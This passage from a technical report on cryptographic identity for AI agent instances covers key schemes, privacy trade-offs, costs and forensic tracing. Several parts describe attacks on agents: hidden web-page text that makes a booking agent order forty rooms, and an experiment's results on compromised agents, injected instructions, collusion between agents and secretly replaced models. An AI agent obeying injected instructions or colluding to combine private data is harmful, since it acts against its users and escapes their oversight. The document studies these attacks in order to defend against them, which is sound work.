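Hardware prevents an attacker from copying the key, but an attacker who controls the instance can still request signatures for as long as he has access, and they will look the same as any others. Ganesan has also not built a full version of the Agent Authenticator and reports no measurements of its speed or reliability.

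### Changed software behind a valid key

An instance can have its own key and still run the wrong software. SPIRE usually issues an identity based on the machine, the user account and the program's location, so a tampered program can get one if it runs in the right place. The hotel would then see valid signatures from the expected name.

Red Hat's *Who really built that?* (2026) describes a way to tie the identity of a running agent to a record of who built it. The company applied it to the agent card, a document that describes an agent to other agents. When an automated build produces the card, a public service called Sigstore issues a certificate that expires within minutes and names the build process. The build signs the card together with a note of the source code it came from, enters the signature in a public log that nobody can rewrite, and discards the key. On the running system, Red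 Hat's software checks this signature and uses SPIRE to check that the card belongs to the program presenting it.

This catches a card that someone changed after the build, but it covers only the card, not the agent's whole program. It also accepts cards with no build signature, even in strict mode, so that older agents keep working. Someone who can replace a card could try replacing it with an unsigned one. SPIRE has an experimental feature that goes further by refusing a certificate to any program whose image is unsigned.

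Even complete build records would not distinguish two instances started from the same signed image, because both have the same build history. If the image contains a key by mistake, the build signature covers the key too and the image passes the check.

### Missing and leftover records

An instance key identifies an instance only if the platform has recorded which instance received it. Red Hat's comparison of SPIRE and Sigstore lists no audit trail for SPIRE, so a platform shouldn't count on the issuing system to keep this record. Platforms often discover a missing entry only after a complaint, when the complainant, such as a hotel, produces a valid signature and the platform cannot find the key in its records. The platform can prevent most such cases by writing the entry before it releases the key and withholding the key if the write fails.

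Leftover entries cause the opposite error. If the record still shows an instance as running after it has ended, and a thief signs with its key, investigators will blame an instance that no longer existed. The platform can find these entries by regularly comparing its record with the processes that are running. But Kubernetes can report only what it started, so the comparison will miss agents that run as tasks inside a larger program.

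Credentials left over after an instance ends are more dangerous when they are long-lived. The sample credential in Sharif's draft is valid for three months, even though the draft ties each credential to a specific instance. On the example platform, it would outlast a typical instance by nearly three months.

### Hijacked agents

Giving the travel agency's agent its own key doesn't stop hidden text on a web page from making it order forty rooms. Attestation doesn't help either, because the agent's software has not changed and only the order looks suspicious. Sharif excludes such attacks from his draft, which is meant only to keep the resulting action within agreed limits and on record.

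Ganesan would set those limits in a mandate, a statement signed by a person that lists the services the agent may use and what it may do there. The Agent Authenticator signs only what the mandate allows. It takes the website's address from the connection rather than from the model's text, so an attacker can't trick the model into logging in to a site outside the mandate. For risky actions, a person must approve the specific request on a phone or other device.

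A hijacked agent can still do harm within its mandate. If the travel agency allows bookings of any size, the order for 40 rooms will go through. The agency could require approval for every booking, but Ganesan acknowledges that people who receive many such requests may approve them without reading them. After the attack, the instance key still shows which of the 30 copies placed the order, so the platform can examine the pages that copy had read.

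### What an experiment with agent identities tested

Experiments on these arrangements are scarce. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, simulated eight universities that each ran five agents, for offices such as admissions and financial aid. Each agent had its own key pair, and its identity was a hash of its public key. In trials using two of the universities, they tried 14 attacks, most of them 75 times (five wordings on five language models, with three repeats). A panel of five language models judged whether the defences had stopped each attack. The researchers then added their checks one at a time.

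In the simplest attack, an outsider with no account asked for a student's grades. Without defences, the attack failed 20% of the time, and only because the model happened to refuse. Once the system required a signed request, the attack failed every time.

| Attack | Stopped with no defences | Stopped once identity was required | Stopped with all blocking checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without credentials | 20% | 100% | 100% |
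| Compromised agent | 44% | 61% | 67% |
| Malicious insider | 96% | 87% | 81% |
| Hidden instructions in data | 51% | 53% | 52% |
| Collusion to combine private data | 31% | 21% | 32% |
| Secretly replaced model | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The perfect score against outsiders follows from the design, since the software rejects any request without a key before it reaches a model. The 20% baseline is less certain because some models returned empty replies during those runs, and the judges may have scored them as real answers.

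The identity check did little once the attacker was inside, as the middle rows show. Nguyen and Husain treat swings of 10 to 25 points as noise, so neither the apparent improvement against compromised agents nor the apparent decline against insiders means much. The agents in these attacks were entitled to their keys.

Attestation needs to cover more than the key. When the researchers switched an agent to a different model without changing its key or certificate, the identity check never detected the switch. A further check compared the running model, its tools and a hash of its instructions with approved versions, and detected the switch every time. It relied on an accurate report from the machine running the agent, so an attacker who controlled that machine could have falsified the report.

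The experiment tested whether identity checks keep outsiders out, not whether they can show which insider acted. None of the 14 attacks required anyone to tell two copies of the same agent apart. Nguyen and Husain did not test a stolen private key either. Their "stolen certificate" attack used a certificate that no recognised authority had signed. They also left out key renewal. Because an agent's identity was a hash of its key, each renewal would have given the agent a new identity.

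The system kept a signed log naming the agent behind each permitted database access. In a short test, the software detected every change the researchers made to existing entries, but missed entries deleted from the end of the log. The test did not check whether the original entries named the right agent.

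## Letting the platform key vouch for instance keys

The hotel can learn little from an instance key unless something connects it to the platform. In two-level signing, the platform key signs a short statement about each instance key, and the instance sends that statement with its requests. The hotel needs only the platform's public key to check both the statement and the request. The platform could list every instance key in its key directory instead, but it would have to add 1,500 keys a minute, and every site would have to keep fetching the list.

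*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) sets out a detailed version of this approach for the web. It proposes a way for agents to identify themselves to websites and get permission to act. Hardt, who works for the identity company Hellō, published the current version in September 2026 as an individual draft, which no IETF working group has adopted.

### A worked message

Suppose the platform starts an instance of the travel agency's booking agent at 10:00. The instance generates a key pair and sends the public half to the platform. After checking what software is asking, the platform signs an "agent token", a short structured text with these fields:

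| Field | Value in the example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | https://platform.example | Names the platform that signed the token |
| `sub` | aauth:k7q3p9@platform.example | Gives the agent a label |
| `cnf` | The instance's public key | Ties the token to the key that will sign the requests |
| `iat` and `exp` | 10:00 and 11:00 | Give the times of issue and expiry |
| `jti` | A unique number | Identifies this particular token |

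The `cnf` field links the instance's key to the platform's. A thief who copies the token can't use it without the matching private key, which the instance never sends. The label doesn't have to identify anyone. The platform can choose a random string, as here, or something like "travel-agency-17", which would let every site see whose agent it was.

At 10:07 the instance orders a room. It signs the request's method, the website's name, the path of the page and the header that contains the token, and it adds the time. The hotel's server then takes four steps:

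1. It confirms that the signature covers all these parts and is no more than 60 seconds old.
2. It reads the platform's name in the token and looks up the platform's public key, which it has usually stored already.
3. It uses that key to check the token, and confirms that the token has not expired.
4. It takes the instance's public key from `cnf` and uses it to check the signature on the request.

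The server doesn't need to store the instance's public key, because the next request will bring it again.

These rules are stricter than Web Bot Auth's minimum. AAuth ties each signature to one method and one path, and the 60-second limit leaves little time to reuse it. But the signature doesn't cover the content of the booking form unless the hotel announces that it requires a signed digest.

A hotel that wants lasting evidence has to save more than the order. Platforms replace their own keys too, and once a platform removes a key from its published set, nobody can fetch it to recheck an old token. Hardt advises sites that need such evidence to archive the signed request, the token, the result of the check and a trusted timestamp. They can also save a copy of the platform's public key.

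### Durable and ephemeral keys

An agent that stays on someone's phone for months needs to renew its token many times. *AAuth Bootstrap Guidance* (Hardt, 2026) recommends two keys for agents on phones, desktops and the web. The durable key lasts as long as the installation and is used only with the platform. The ephemeral key signs requests to websites and is replaced with each token.

To renew its token, the agent generates a new ephemeral key pair and uses its durable key to sign a statement naming the new public key. It sends this statement to the platform in a request signed with the new ephemeral key, which proves that it holds both keys. The platform finds the agent's enrolment by its durable key, decides whether it still trusts the agent and, if so, issues a token with the new public key in `cnf`. The agent then discards the old ephemeral key.

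A token typically lasts an hour, though a cautious platform might choose 5 to 15 minutes. A thief with an ephemeral key can sign only until the token expires, while one with the durable key can keep obtaining new tokens until the platform cancels the enrolment, so the durable key needs better protection. On a phone, it can stay in secure hardware. The durable key is used only at renewal, so a slow security chip doesn't delay ordinary requests.

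The label stays the same through these renewals. Hardt describes it as identifying a specific instance, but his guidance attaches it to an installation, which survives restarts. If the phone's owner restarts the app three times in a day, all the runs share one label. An investigator can still separate them by their ephemeral keys, because each key exists only in the app's memory and the agent must make a new one after a restart.

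The guidance, last issued in May 2026, defers coverage of agents in data centres to a later version. The example platform could work without durable keys. Each instance would generate one key when it starts, receive one token for it, and discard both when it ends.

### A cheaper variant: the platform signs a label

A platform can also label its instances without giving them keys. It signs each request with the platform key, as in Web Bot Auth, and the signature also covers an extra header that names the instance, such as a hypothetical "Agent-Instance: k7q3p9". Meunier and Major already allow agents to sign extra headers, so the platform and the sites would only have to agree on a name and a format. Sites that don't recognise the header can ignore it, and others can log, limit or block requests by label.

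The hotel has to trust the platform to label requests correctly. Meunier and Major observe that "contextual assertions are only worth as much as the party making them". A fault in the signing component could attach one instance's label to another instance's request. If the component accepts whatever label the calling software supplies, an attacker who controls one instance could also get a signature under another instance's label. The component should therefore identify the calling instance itself. Such precautions don't stop a dishonest platform from naming whichever customer it likes.

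A signed label is still better evidence than a platform signature alone, because the platform commits to an attribution when it signs, as it does with separate customer keys. That may be enough for a site that trusts the platform and mainly wants to block one agent without blocking the other 29,999.

### What the second key adds

A dishonest platform can defeat two-level signing as well. It can generate a key pair, sign a token that ties the public key to a small shop's label, and place an order signed with the private key. The order will pass all the hotel's checks. Hardt acknowledges that the claims in a token are only as trustworthy as the platform that signed it.

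The second key is more useful against theft and mistakes. A thief who steals an instance key can sign under one label until the token expires, whereas a thief who could send commands to the signing component in the single-key variant might be able to use every label. The platform key also signs one token per instance instead of some 200 requests, so the platform can keep it on a more restricted system. If the platform records the wrong label for an instance, all of that instance's requests still verify with the same public key, so an investigator can see that they belong together, and changing one entry corrects the label for all of them.

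Whether the instance key also protects against a dishonest platform depends on where the instance runs. The example platform runs the instances on its own machines and could copy a key out of memory, so the travel agency couldn't show that its agent did not sign an order. If the agency instead ran the agent on its own hardware and kept the key in a security chip, the platform couldn't sign with that key. To forge an order, the platform would have to certify another key, and the order would contain a public key that the agency's chip never held.

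The platform could still claim that the agency had enrolled two devices. A public token log that nobody can rewrite would help settle the dispute. If sites refused any token missing from the log, the agency could watch for tokens with its label that it had never requested. Hardt suggests tamper-evident logs for the checks that sites perform, and a log of issued tokens would extend the same idea to the platform.

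Two levels of keys add nothing if one party holds both. Hardt's AAuth draft is inconsistent on this point. It allows an agent on a user's own machine to sign its own tokens, but elsewhere requires every agent to hold a token from a separate provider. An agent that signs its own tokens shows only that it belongs to whoever controls a certain domain, which an ordinary key directory would also show.

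Where the key is held also determines how to classify a product such as Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which distinguishes individual agent identities from a blueprint that many of them share. If the blueprint holds the credential, whoever controls it can act as any agent made from it, and an agent's name is only that party's claim about which agent acted. If each agent identity holds its own credential, the design is closer to an instance key, provided that only one copy runs under each identity. An administrator's screen can show separate names under either design, so a buyer should find out where the credential is held before relying on those names as evidence.

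### How a lasting label exposes users

The hotel wants a lasting label so that it can recognise an abusive agent when it returns, but such a label also lets sites track the agent's user. In AAuth's simplest mode, an agent shows the same label at every site. Each agent belongs to exactly one person or organisation, so Hardt calls the label "a globally correlatable pseudonym for the person".

Suppose a traveller's personal assistant books a hotel near a cancer clinic, orders from a pharmacy and applies for a job. A company that obtained all three sites' logs could use the label to link their entries. Flanagan argues that an agent's requests may reveal more than web browsing because they can show what someone was trying to achieve and under what constraints. Visits to airline sites reveal an interest in flying, but instructions to an agent might also reveal the traveller's budget and reason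 for the trip.

The risk depends on the kind of agent. If an instance serves one traveller for 20 minutes and its label then disappears, the label reveals little about the traveller. A label shared by the travel agency's whole deployment reveals more about the agency than about its clients. If an assistant on someone's phone keeps the same label for years, that label is nearly as revealing as the person's name.

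Meunier and Major advise implementers to avoid long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, to support key replacement, and to avoid signing information that could link activity in different contexts. However, Web Bot Auth recognises a signer by its URL, which stays the same when the key changes, so replacing the key doesn't protect a person who is the only user of a URL. Meunier and Major accept that their protocol reduces anonymity and tell anyone whose agent should not identify itself to choose a different protocol.

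Fetching keys can also reveal which customer's agent visited a site. Whoever runs a key directory learns which sites fetch it, so if every customer has a separate directory, each fetch links a site to a customer. Under two-level signing, every site fetches the same platform key set, so the fetch doesn't show which agent visited. This matters most when the agent runs on the customer's own equipment, because a platform that hosts the agent can see its traffic anyway.

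### Who can unmask the user

Several designs try to hide the user from websites while still letting someone trace a harmful action. In a group signature scheme, any member can sign on behalf of the group, and only a designated party, the opener, can tell which member signed. The split-knowledge design, from China, divides the identity records between two government agencies.

| Design | Can two sites link one agent's visits by its signatures? | Who can unmask the user? |
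|---|---|---|
| One lasting label | Yes | The platform |
| A different label and key for each site | No | Whoever assigns the labels |
| Short-lived keys without a lasting label | Only until the key changes | The platform, while it keeps its key-to-instance record |
| Group signatures | No | The opener, with the platform's customer records |
| China's split-knowledge design | Yes, by the agent's public identifier | A legal authority that compels both agencies |

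The middle column covers only the signatures and what comes with them, not the names or payment cards an agent gives the sites.

### Labels and keys that change

A platform can use the agent's internal name, the site's name and a secret to compute a different label for the agent at each site. A hotel and an airline then see different labels, and only someone with the secret can match them to the same agent.

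AAuth applies the idea to people. In three of its five modes, the agent shows the site a token from a "person server", a service that the user chooses to vouch for them. The token doesn't contain the agent's label, and the server should give the user a different identifier at each site. The identifier at a given site stays the same even if the user switches agents, so the hotel can still bar an abusive user.

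Hardt concedes that an AAuth agent signs with one key everywhere, so sites that compare keys can link its visits even if its labels differ. The agent could avoid this by using a separate key and token for each site, but an instance that visited five sites would then need five of each. The token also contains the person server's address, which can identify the user. Hardt describes a minimal server for one person with a handful of agents, and every site those agents visited would see the same address.

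Replacing keys often limits the period over which sites can link visits, but only if the label changes too. In AAuth, the label stays the same until the agent gets a new durable key. If the label also changed every hour, the hotel couldn't recognise an agent it had blocked a few hours earlier. Keys and signatures archived as evidence can still be linked, which also weakens the protection. Hardt therefore recommends limiting how long sites keep them and who may see them.

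AAuth splits the information needed to identify a user between the person server and the agent's provider. The person server holds the user's identity and the sites the agent has asked to use, and it doesn't report these to the provider. The provider sees enrolments and renewals but not the requests to websites. This separation works when the agent runs on the user's own phone, but it fails on the example platform because the platform runs the agents and could match every label and key to a customer.

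Sites also learn less about sub-agents than they would under Sharif's delegation chain. Hardt removed a field that listed the agents further up the chain, reasoning that a site has no relationship with them and can't evaluate them. When a sub-agent works with tokens from a person server, the hotel sees the sub-agent's key but not whose sub-agent it is. The person server keeps that record, so an investigator has to request it there.

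### Group signatures

In a group signature scheme, every member has a separate signing key, but one public key checks all the members' signatures. If all 30,000 instances formed one group, the hotel would learn that one of them had placed the order, but not which one. It also couldn't tell whether two orders came from the same instance. The opener, the party that can trace a signature to its signer, could identify the instance.

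In some schemes, the opener can also prove that it named the right member. That would improve on a platform key, where the hotel has to trust the platform's account of which instance acted. But the proof would identify only the member's key, so the hotel would still depend on the platform's records for the customer's name.

This privacy would prevent the hotel from linking one request to the next. The hotel therefore couldn't limit or block a single instance by its signatures, which is one of the main reasons to have instance keys. If the platform is the opener, it can unmask every user by itself. An outside opener would prevent this only if the platform neither hosted the agents nor kept other records of their requests.

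Group signatures don't fit the current web protocols. An AAuth token contains a specific public key, which would still identify the instance. Meunier and Major place anonymous authentication outside the scope of Web Bot Auth.

### China's split-knowledge design

*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* describes a national system in which neither of two agencies can unmask a user alone. Three of the paper's four authors work for state bodies that take part in the system. The paper predates the system's public launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and reports no measurements, so it is evidence of how the system is intended to work but not of how well it works.

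A person who wants to link an agent to themselves starts with the State Information Center (SIC), which belongs to the national planning agency. SIC sends the person to an identity service run by the Ministry of Public Security. The ministry verifies the person's identity, partly through a facial check, and gives SIC a reference number instead of a name. Any other service would receive a different number for the same person. SIC records the public keys of the person's agents under that number and issues each agent a credential, which shows that the agent is linked to a verified person without revealing who it is.

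If the agent then places a fraudulent order, the hotel has a record of the credential the agent presented. A legal authority can require SIC to hand over the reference number for that agent, and then require the ministry to say whose number it is. Only that authority ever holds both pieces of information, so a thief who stole one agency's database could not use it alone to link names to agents.

Both agencies belong to the same state, and an authority that can compel both faces no technical barrier to tracing someone improperly. Each agency can log its own step, but no oversight body can currently combine the logs to review a complete trace, and the system doesn't notify the person traced. According to the paper, a threshold scheme, in which a minimum number of parties must cooperate cryptographically, would resist abuse better, but the state would probably appoint those parties too, and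 legitimate traces would fail when too few of them were available.

The system hides a user's name better than the user's movements, because an agent shows the same public identifier everywhere and sites that compare records can follow it. SIC can also see which agents share an owner. The system is also less precise than an instance key. Sub-agents that use their parent's connection also use the parent's signing key, so a trace can reach the right owner without showing which agent acted.

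The example platform could not adopt the design unchanged, because the design assumes that people run agents on their own computers, phones or cloud accounts. A platform could still apply the principle by keeping only customer numbers and leaving the names with a separate company. This would protect customers from a leak at either company, but not from a court with power over both.

A hotel that has lost money can't unmask the user itself and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace. The trace may lead to the wrong person, because someone planning a fraud could pay a stranger to link the agent in the stranger's name, and every check would succeed. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* predicts a black market in such identities, like those that have formed around other real-name systems.

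## Counting the cost at scale

Privacy protections and precise attribution both cost money, and most of the cost depends on how many instances a platform starts, how long they run and how many requests they send. Readers can adapt the estimates below to another platform by changing six numbers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example platform |
|---|---|---|
| N | Instances running at once | 30,000 |
| L | Mean life of an instance | 1,200 seconds |
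| r | Signed requests per instance per second | 1/6 |
| C | Customers | 1,000 |
| e | Size of one key's entry in a directory | 200 bytes |
| D | Time each key stays in the directory | At least L |

To keep N instances running, the platform must start N / L = 25 new ones every second, or 2.16 million a day. If it uses instance keys, each new instance needs one. Together, the instances send N × r = 5,000 requests a second, or 432 million a day. Every request needs one signature with either type of key.

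| | Platform key | Customer keys | Instance keys in a public directory | Two-level signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New keys a day | Almost none | About 33, if replaced monthly | 2.16 million | 2.16 million |
| Signatures a second | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,025 |
| Directory size | 200 bytes | 200 KB | 6 MB to 432 MB | 200 bytes |
| Checks per request | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, or 1 if the site remembers the token |
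| Log entries a day needed to identify the instance | 432 million | 432 million | 2.16 million | 2.16 million |

Two-level signing adds only 25 signatures a second because the platform key signs one token for each new instance, and a typical instance ends before its one-hour token expires.

The signatures are small and take little computing power to make and check. Meunier and Major's sample directory uses Ed25519, a form of EdDSA. According to AWS (2025), Ed25519 produces 64-byte signatures with 32-byte public keys and signs faster than a comparable older method. If one processor core can make 20,000 such signatures a second or check 10,000, a cautious assumption for a modern server, the platform needs about a quarter of a core to sign everything. Checking takes half a core, spread over all the websites that the agents visit, or a full core if every site checks both signatures in two-level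 signing.

A busy site can save even this work by checking one signature and then giving the agent a session credential for its later requests, as Meunier and Major describe. But anyone who stole the credential could reuse it, and the site would have no signed evidence of what the agent did after the first request.

### Why instance keys don't fit in a public directory

The size of a directory is e × (N / L) × D. An entry like Meunier and Major's sample is about 180 bytes without spaces, so e is roughly 200 bytes. If the platform lists only the keys of running instances, D equals L and the directory holds 30,000 keys, or 6 MB. If it lists each key for a day, the directory holds 2.16 million keys, or 432 MB.

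The smaller file goes out of date almost at once. A minute after a site fetches it, the site's copy lacks the keys of 1,500 running instances, and after 20 minutes it lacks the keys of most running instances. A site that receives an unknown key can fetch the directory again. If each instance visits five sites, and each visit by a new instance triggers a fetch, the platform would serve the 6 MB file up to 125 times a second, or 750 MB per second. Meunier and Major recommend letting sites check whether a directory has changed before they download it, but this would help little here because the directory would change 25 times a second.

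Sites also have good reason to refuse such a large file. Anyone can put any URL in a request, so an attacker could direct a site to a huge file and tie up its server. A list with more keys takes longer to search, too. Meunier and Major therefore advise sites to limit both the size of a directory and the number of keys in it. They don't say what either limit should be, so a site could accept 30,000 keys, but a platform can't count on it. If a site rejects the directory, it can't attribute any of the requests to the platform.

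Signing the directory response with every listed key, as Meunier and Major recommend, makes matters worse. The signatures go in the response's headers and take about 270 bytes per key. For 30,000 keys, the headers would total 8 MB, but many web programs accept only tens of kilobytes. Any change to the list also invalidates all the signatures, so the platform would have to collect 30,000 new ones from its instances. Even 1,000 customer keys in one directory would need 270 KB of headers. Sites that fetch a directory directly may accept its keys without these signatures, but a platform that wants to supply the signatures should give each customer a separate directory.

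Customer directories also scale better because the registry Cloudflare proposed leaves out the keys. A registry covering 1,000 customers takes up about 80 KB and changes only when a customer joins or leaves.

The platform could go further and give every instance its own small key file at its own URL. The 125 fetches a second would then transfer only 25 KB of key data. But under Web Bot Auth each URL would count as a new signer with no history, and an instance's first request to each site would have to wait for a key fetch.

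Two-level signing avoids the fetch by including the instance's public key in the request, which makes the request longer. A token like the one in the booking example would add roughly 600 bytes, or 3 MB a second at 5,000 requests a second, compared with as much as 750 MB a second for the public directory. Compression can reduce this further because, as Meunier and Major note, newer versions of HTTP can send a repeated header value once per connection and then refer back to it. This works for an unchanged token but not for a fresh signature.

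### What a cloud key service charges

Many platforms would keep an important signing key in a service such as AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), which signs on request so that the platform's own software never handles the key. In August 2026, AWS charged $1 a month for each key. Its pricing example for an elliptic-curve key, the family that includes Ed25519, used a rate of $0.15 per 10,000 signatures. At those prices, the example platform would pay the following amounts for a 30-day month.

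| Arrangement | Charge for keys | Charge for signatures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform key | $1 | $194,400 | $194,401 |
| Customer keys | $1,000 | $194,400 | $195,400 |
| Instance keys, all held in KMS | $30,000 to $90,000 | $194,400 | $224,400 to $284,400 |
| Two-level signing, with only the platform key in KMS | $1 | $972 | $973 |

The cost of instance keys is a range because it depends on whether AWS bills a full hour for a key that exists for 20 minutes. Two-level signing is 200 times cheaper than a platform key because each instance signs its roughly 200 requests with a key in its own memory, at almost no cost. This saving weakens the protection of the instance keys, because an attacker inside the instance could copy them.

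The limits on speed favour two-level signing too. AWS's *Request quotas*, as of September 2026, gave these default limits for one account in one region:

| Operation | Default limit per second | What the example platform needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signing or checking with elliptic-curve keys | 1,000 | 5,000 if KMS signs every request, 25 under two-level signing |
| Creating a key that stays in KMS | 5 | 25 for instance keys |
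| Scheduling a key for deletion | 15 | 25 for instance keys |
| Generating an Ed25519 key pair for use outside KMS | 100 | 25 |

All the elliptic-curve keys in an account share the limit of 1,000, so splitting the platform key into 1,000 customer keys doesn't help. Creating the customer keys isn't an obstacle, since it would take less than four minutes at five a second. AWS will consider raising any of these limits.

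A platform with a single key could avoid the $194,400 monthly KMS charge by keeping the key on its own server, where signing would cost almost nothing but the key would be easier to steal. It could also rent dedicated security hardware. In AWS's pricing example, two such devices cost $2,380.80 for a 31-day month. If two devices could sign fast enough, the platform would pay about an eightieth of the KMS charge.

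Vercel, which hosts web applications, bills for each signing operation and charges nothing per key, so customer keys would cost the same there as a platform key. A certificate authority that charges for each certificate would be a poor choice for instance keys, because even at one cent per certificate the daily bill would be $21,600.

### How much machinery SPIRE needs

A platform that issues instance keys with SPIRE must also pay for servers. SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* recommends eight servers, each with 16 processor cores and 16 GB of memory, for 10,000 programs on 5,000 machines, the largest set-up in its recommendations. Four such servers are enough for the same number of programs on up to 1,000 machines.

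The example platform has three times as many instances, and each needs its own registration entry to get a separate key. If it runs 30 instances on each of 1,000 machines and divides them among three regions, four servers per region would total 12 servers and 192 cores. SPIFFE describes its figures as order-of-magnitude guidance from a test environment, and they leave out the database and the network.

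The database is likely to become overloaded first. Each machine's node agent contacts a server every five seconds, and SPIFFE reports that the permission checks at each contact are the biggest bottleneck it has seen. With 1,000 machines, each second the servers would handle 200 contacts and the platform would add 25 registration entries and delete 25 others. Dividing the system into regions helps because each can have its own database.

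The choice of credential also affects the load, because SPIRE can prepare certificates before a program asks for them but has to sign tokens on demand. Every machine also has to run a node agent. SPIRL, which offers a similar system, suggests starting with 64 MB of memory and 2.5% of a core per agent. For 1,000 machines, that comes to about 64 GB and 25 cores.

These amounts are modest for a company that runs 30,000 AI agents, and the engineers who operate the system may well cost more than the machines.

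### Keeping the key-to-instance record

A single platform key is simple to issue but requires a larger log. Since every instance uses the same key, the platform must log each signature separately to identify which instance made a request. This takes N × r entries a second, compared with N / L when each instance has its own key. Customer keys also need the larger log, unless each customer runs only one instance at a time.

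If each entry is 300 bytes, a year's log of signatures comes to about 47 TB and a year's log of instance keys to 237 GB. At an assumed storage price of two cents per GB a month, the platform would pay about $950 a month to store the signature log and $5 to store the key log. Many platforms log every request for other reasons, so their extra cost would be smaller.

The smaller log is also easier to make reliable. A platform can withhold each new key until it has written the log entry, because this happens only 25 times a second. Doing the same for every signature would mean 5,000 waits a second. But each entry in the smaller log matters more, because losing one leaves the platform unable to attribute about 200 requests.

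### When the issuing service fails

If the service that holds a platform key stops working, no agent on the platform can sign. Customer keys held in the same service also become unavailable.

Two-level signing gives the platform some time to recover from an outage, because instances that already have a token can keep signing and only new ones are affected. If every instance lives for exactly 20 minutes, half of those running will lack a token after ten minutes of outage, and all of them will after 20. In general, the affected share equals the length of the outage divided by L or by the token's lifetime, whichever is shorter.

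SPIRE offers some protection against such failures. SPIFFE recommends running several servers with a shared database, because a single server is a single point of failure. Regional servers can also keep issuing certificates while the central server above them is down.

If a crash ends all 30,000 instances and the platform restarts them within a minute, it must issue 500 keys a second, 20 times the usual rate. The platform key could sign 500 tokens a second within AWS's default limit, but KMS would generate only 100 key pairs a second, so the instances would need to generate their own.

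A key directory can also fail. Meunier and Major require sites to keep using their stored copy when a fetch fails, because otherwise an outage would cancel the platform's keys everywhere at once. With a platform key and a stored copy that is good for a day, an hour's outage would affect few sites. With instance keys, though, sites couldn't get the keys of any instance that started during the outage. Sites may also cache a failed lookup for up to five minutes, so if a key reached the directory a few seconds late, a site might not recognise the instance for a quarter of its life.

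### What organisations do in practice

Many organisations haven't decided how their agents should identify themselves. Postman, which sells tools for working with APIs (the interfaces through which programs use one another's services), surveyed 8,953 developers, architects and executives for its 2026 report. ITmedia's *AIエージェントが増えるのに「人間向けAPIのまま」では何が問題か*, a Japanese account of the results, gives these figures:

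| Practice | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Have not begun to deal with agents' credentials and identity | 39.7% |
| Let agents share credentials with ordinary API clients | 30.1% |
| Keep agents' credentials in environment variables or settings files | 22.1% |
| Monitor or audit what agents do | 21.8% |

About a third of organizations give each agent its own identity, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (2026). Only 9% have a process for retiring agents, which is a bad sign for any arrangement that relies on retiring keys.

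Help Net Security also reports that credential sharing is more common among "API-first" companies, which design the API before the software around it (43.2%, compared with 23.0% of companies that aren't API-first at all). But ITmedia gives the same 43.2% as the share of fully API-first organisations that run agents in production. Both could be right, or one outlet may have attached the number to the wrong question, so the finding needs checking against Postman's own report. Even if it holds, the reason may be that API-first companies run more agents and so have more opportunities to share credentials. Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows only correlation, and that the API-first group includes a disproportionate number of executives, who may not know what their teams do each day.

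Postman also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells Passport, which gives agents short-lived identities derived from a longer-lasting one (Help Net Security, *Postman Passport controls API access without exposing credentials*, 2026).

*Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), Gravitee's survey of 900 senior technology leaders in the United States and Britain, found that a lower share of organisations, 17%, give each agent its own identity. One in eight can fully reconstruct what an agent did 30 days earlier. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it too benefits from alarming results. The two surveys asked different groups of people, which may explain part of the gap.

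Neither survey directly measures the choice between a platform key and instance keys. Most API credentials aren't signing keys, and an "agent" in these surveys could be a deployment with many instances. The results do suggest that the volume of keys isn't the main obstacle for most organisations. Only 16% of organisations in Gravitee's survey run more than 150 agents. If 150 instances ran at once and each lived for 20 minutes, the organisation would need one new key every eight seconds, which a single small server could handle. Setting up and maintaining the system is a more likely obstacle.

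### If instances live for ten seconds or ten days

The mean life of an instance affects the results more than any other assumption. The table varies only this lifetime, with 30,000 instances running, the same number of requests and one-hour tokens throughout.

| | 10 seconds | 20 minutes | 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| New instances | 3,000 a second | 25 a second | 3,000 a day |
| Requests per instance | Fewer than 2 | 200 | 144,000 |
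| Tokens signed by the platform key | 3,000 a second | 25 a second | About 8 a second |
| Monthly AWS charge for signing the tokens | $116,640 | $972 | $324 |
| Directory of running instances' keys | 6 MB | 6 MB | 6 MB |
| Directory if keys stay listed for at least a day | 52 GB | 432 MB | 6 MB |

When instances live for only ten seconds, two-level signing loses most of its advantage. The platform has to create a key, check the software and sign a token for each instance, which will send only one or two requests. The token signatures alone exceed AWS's default limit three times over. SPIRE would be too slow, because a new instance might wait up to five seconds, half its lifetime, for its machine's node agent to receive information about it. The reduction in log entries also shrinks from a factor of 200 to less than two.

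The platform could sign these requests with its platform key and include a label for the instance, or it could give a key to each process that runs short-lived instances one after another. Only one instance would hold each key at a time, so the platform could identify the instance from the time of the signature and a record of when each instance ran.

The default AWS limit of 1,000 signatures a second is enough for two-level signing if instances last longer than 30 seconds on average. If the average fell below six seconds, the platform key would sign tokens more often than the instances signed requests.

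If instances live for ten days, each needs about 240 tokens, nearly all of them renewals. Day-long tokens would cut that to ten, but a thief could then use a stolen instance key for up to a day. A public directory also becomes more practical, because only a tenth of the keys change each day and a site could fetch the list daily without missing many. The list would still contain 30,000 keys, since its minimum size depends on how many instances are running, not how long they live. A platform might persuade a few large filtering companies to accept a list that long, but it couldn't expect every hotel to.

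## Tracing a malicious action to one instance

Suppose one instance on the example platform tests stolen card numbers on an online shop. Between 14:00 and 14:18, it sends 180 small orders, each with a different card, to find out which cards the banks still accept. The shop notices the declined payments that evening. The investigation then has five steps:

1. Preserve the requests and their signatures.
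2. Verify the signatures against the key that was valid at the time.
3. Find the instance that sent the requests.
4. Retrieve the instance's configuration, its instructions and its transcript, the record of what the model read, wrote and did.
5. Identify the customer.

The choice between per-instance and per-platform keys determines who can find the instance. With either, the shop can preserve and verify the evidence, but only the platform can retrieve the transcript and name the customer.

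### Preserving and checking the evidence

The shop should save each order as it arrived, with its signature headers, content and arrival time. If a filtering service checks signatures for the shop, that service should save the copy, because it may change or remove headers before passing the request on.

Card-industry rules forbid shops from keeping a card's security code after the payment attempt, so the shop may have to delete part of the order. A signature that covers a digest of the content will still verify, but nobody can recompute the digest to show what the order contained. The payment processor's list of attempted cards and times can replace some of the missing evidence.

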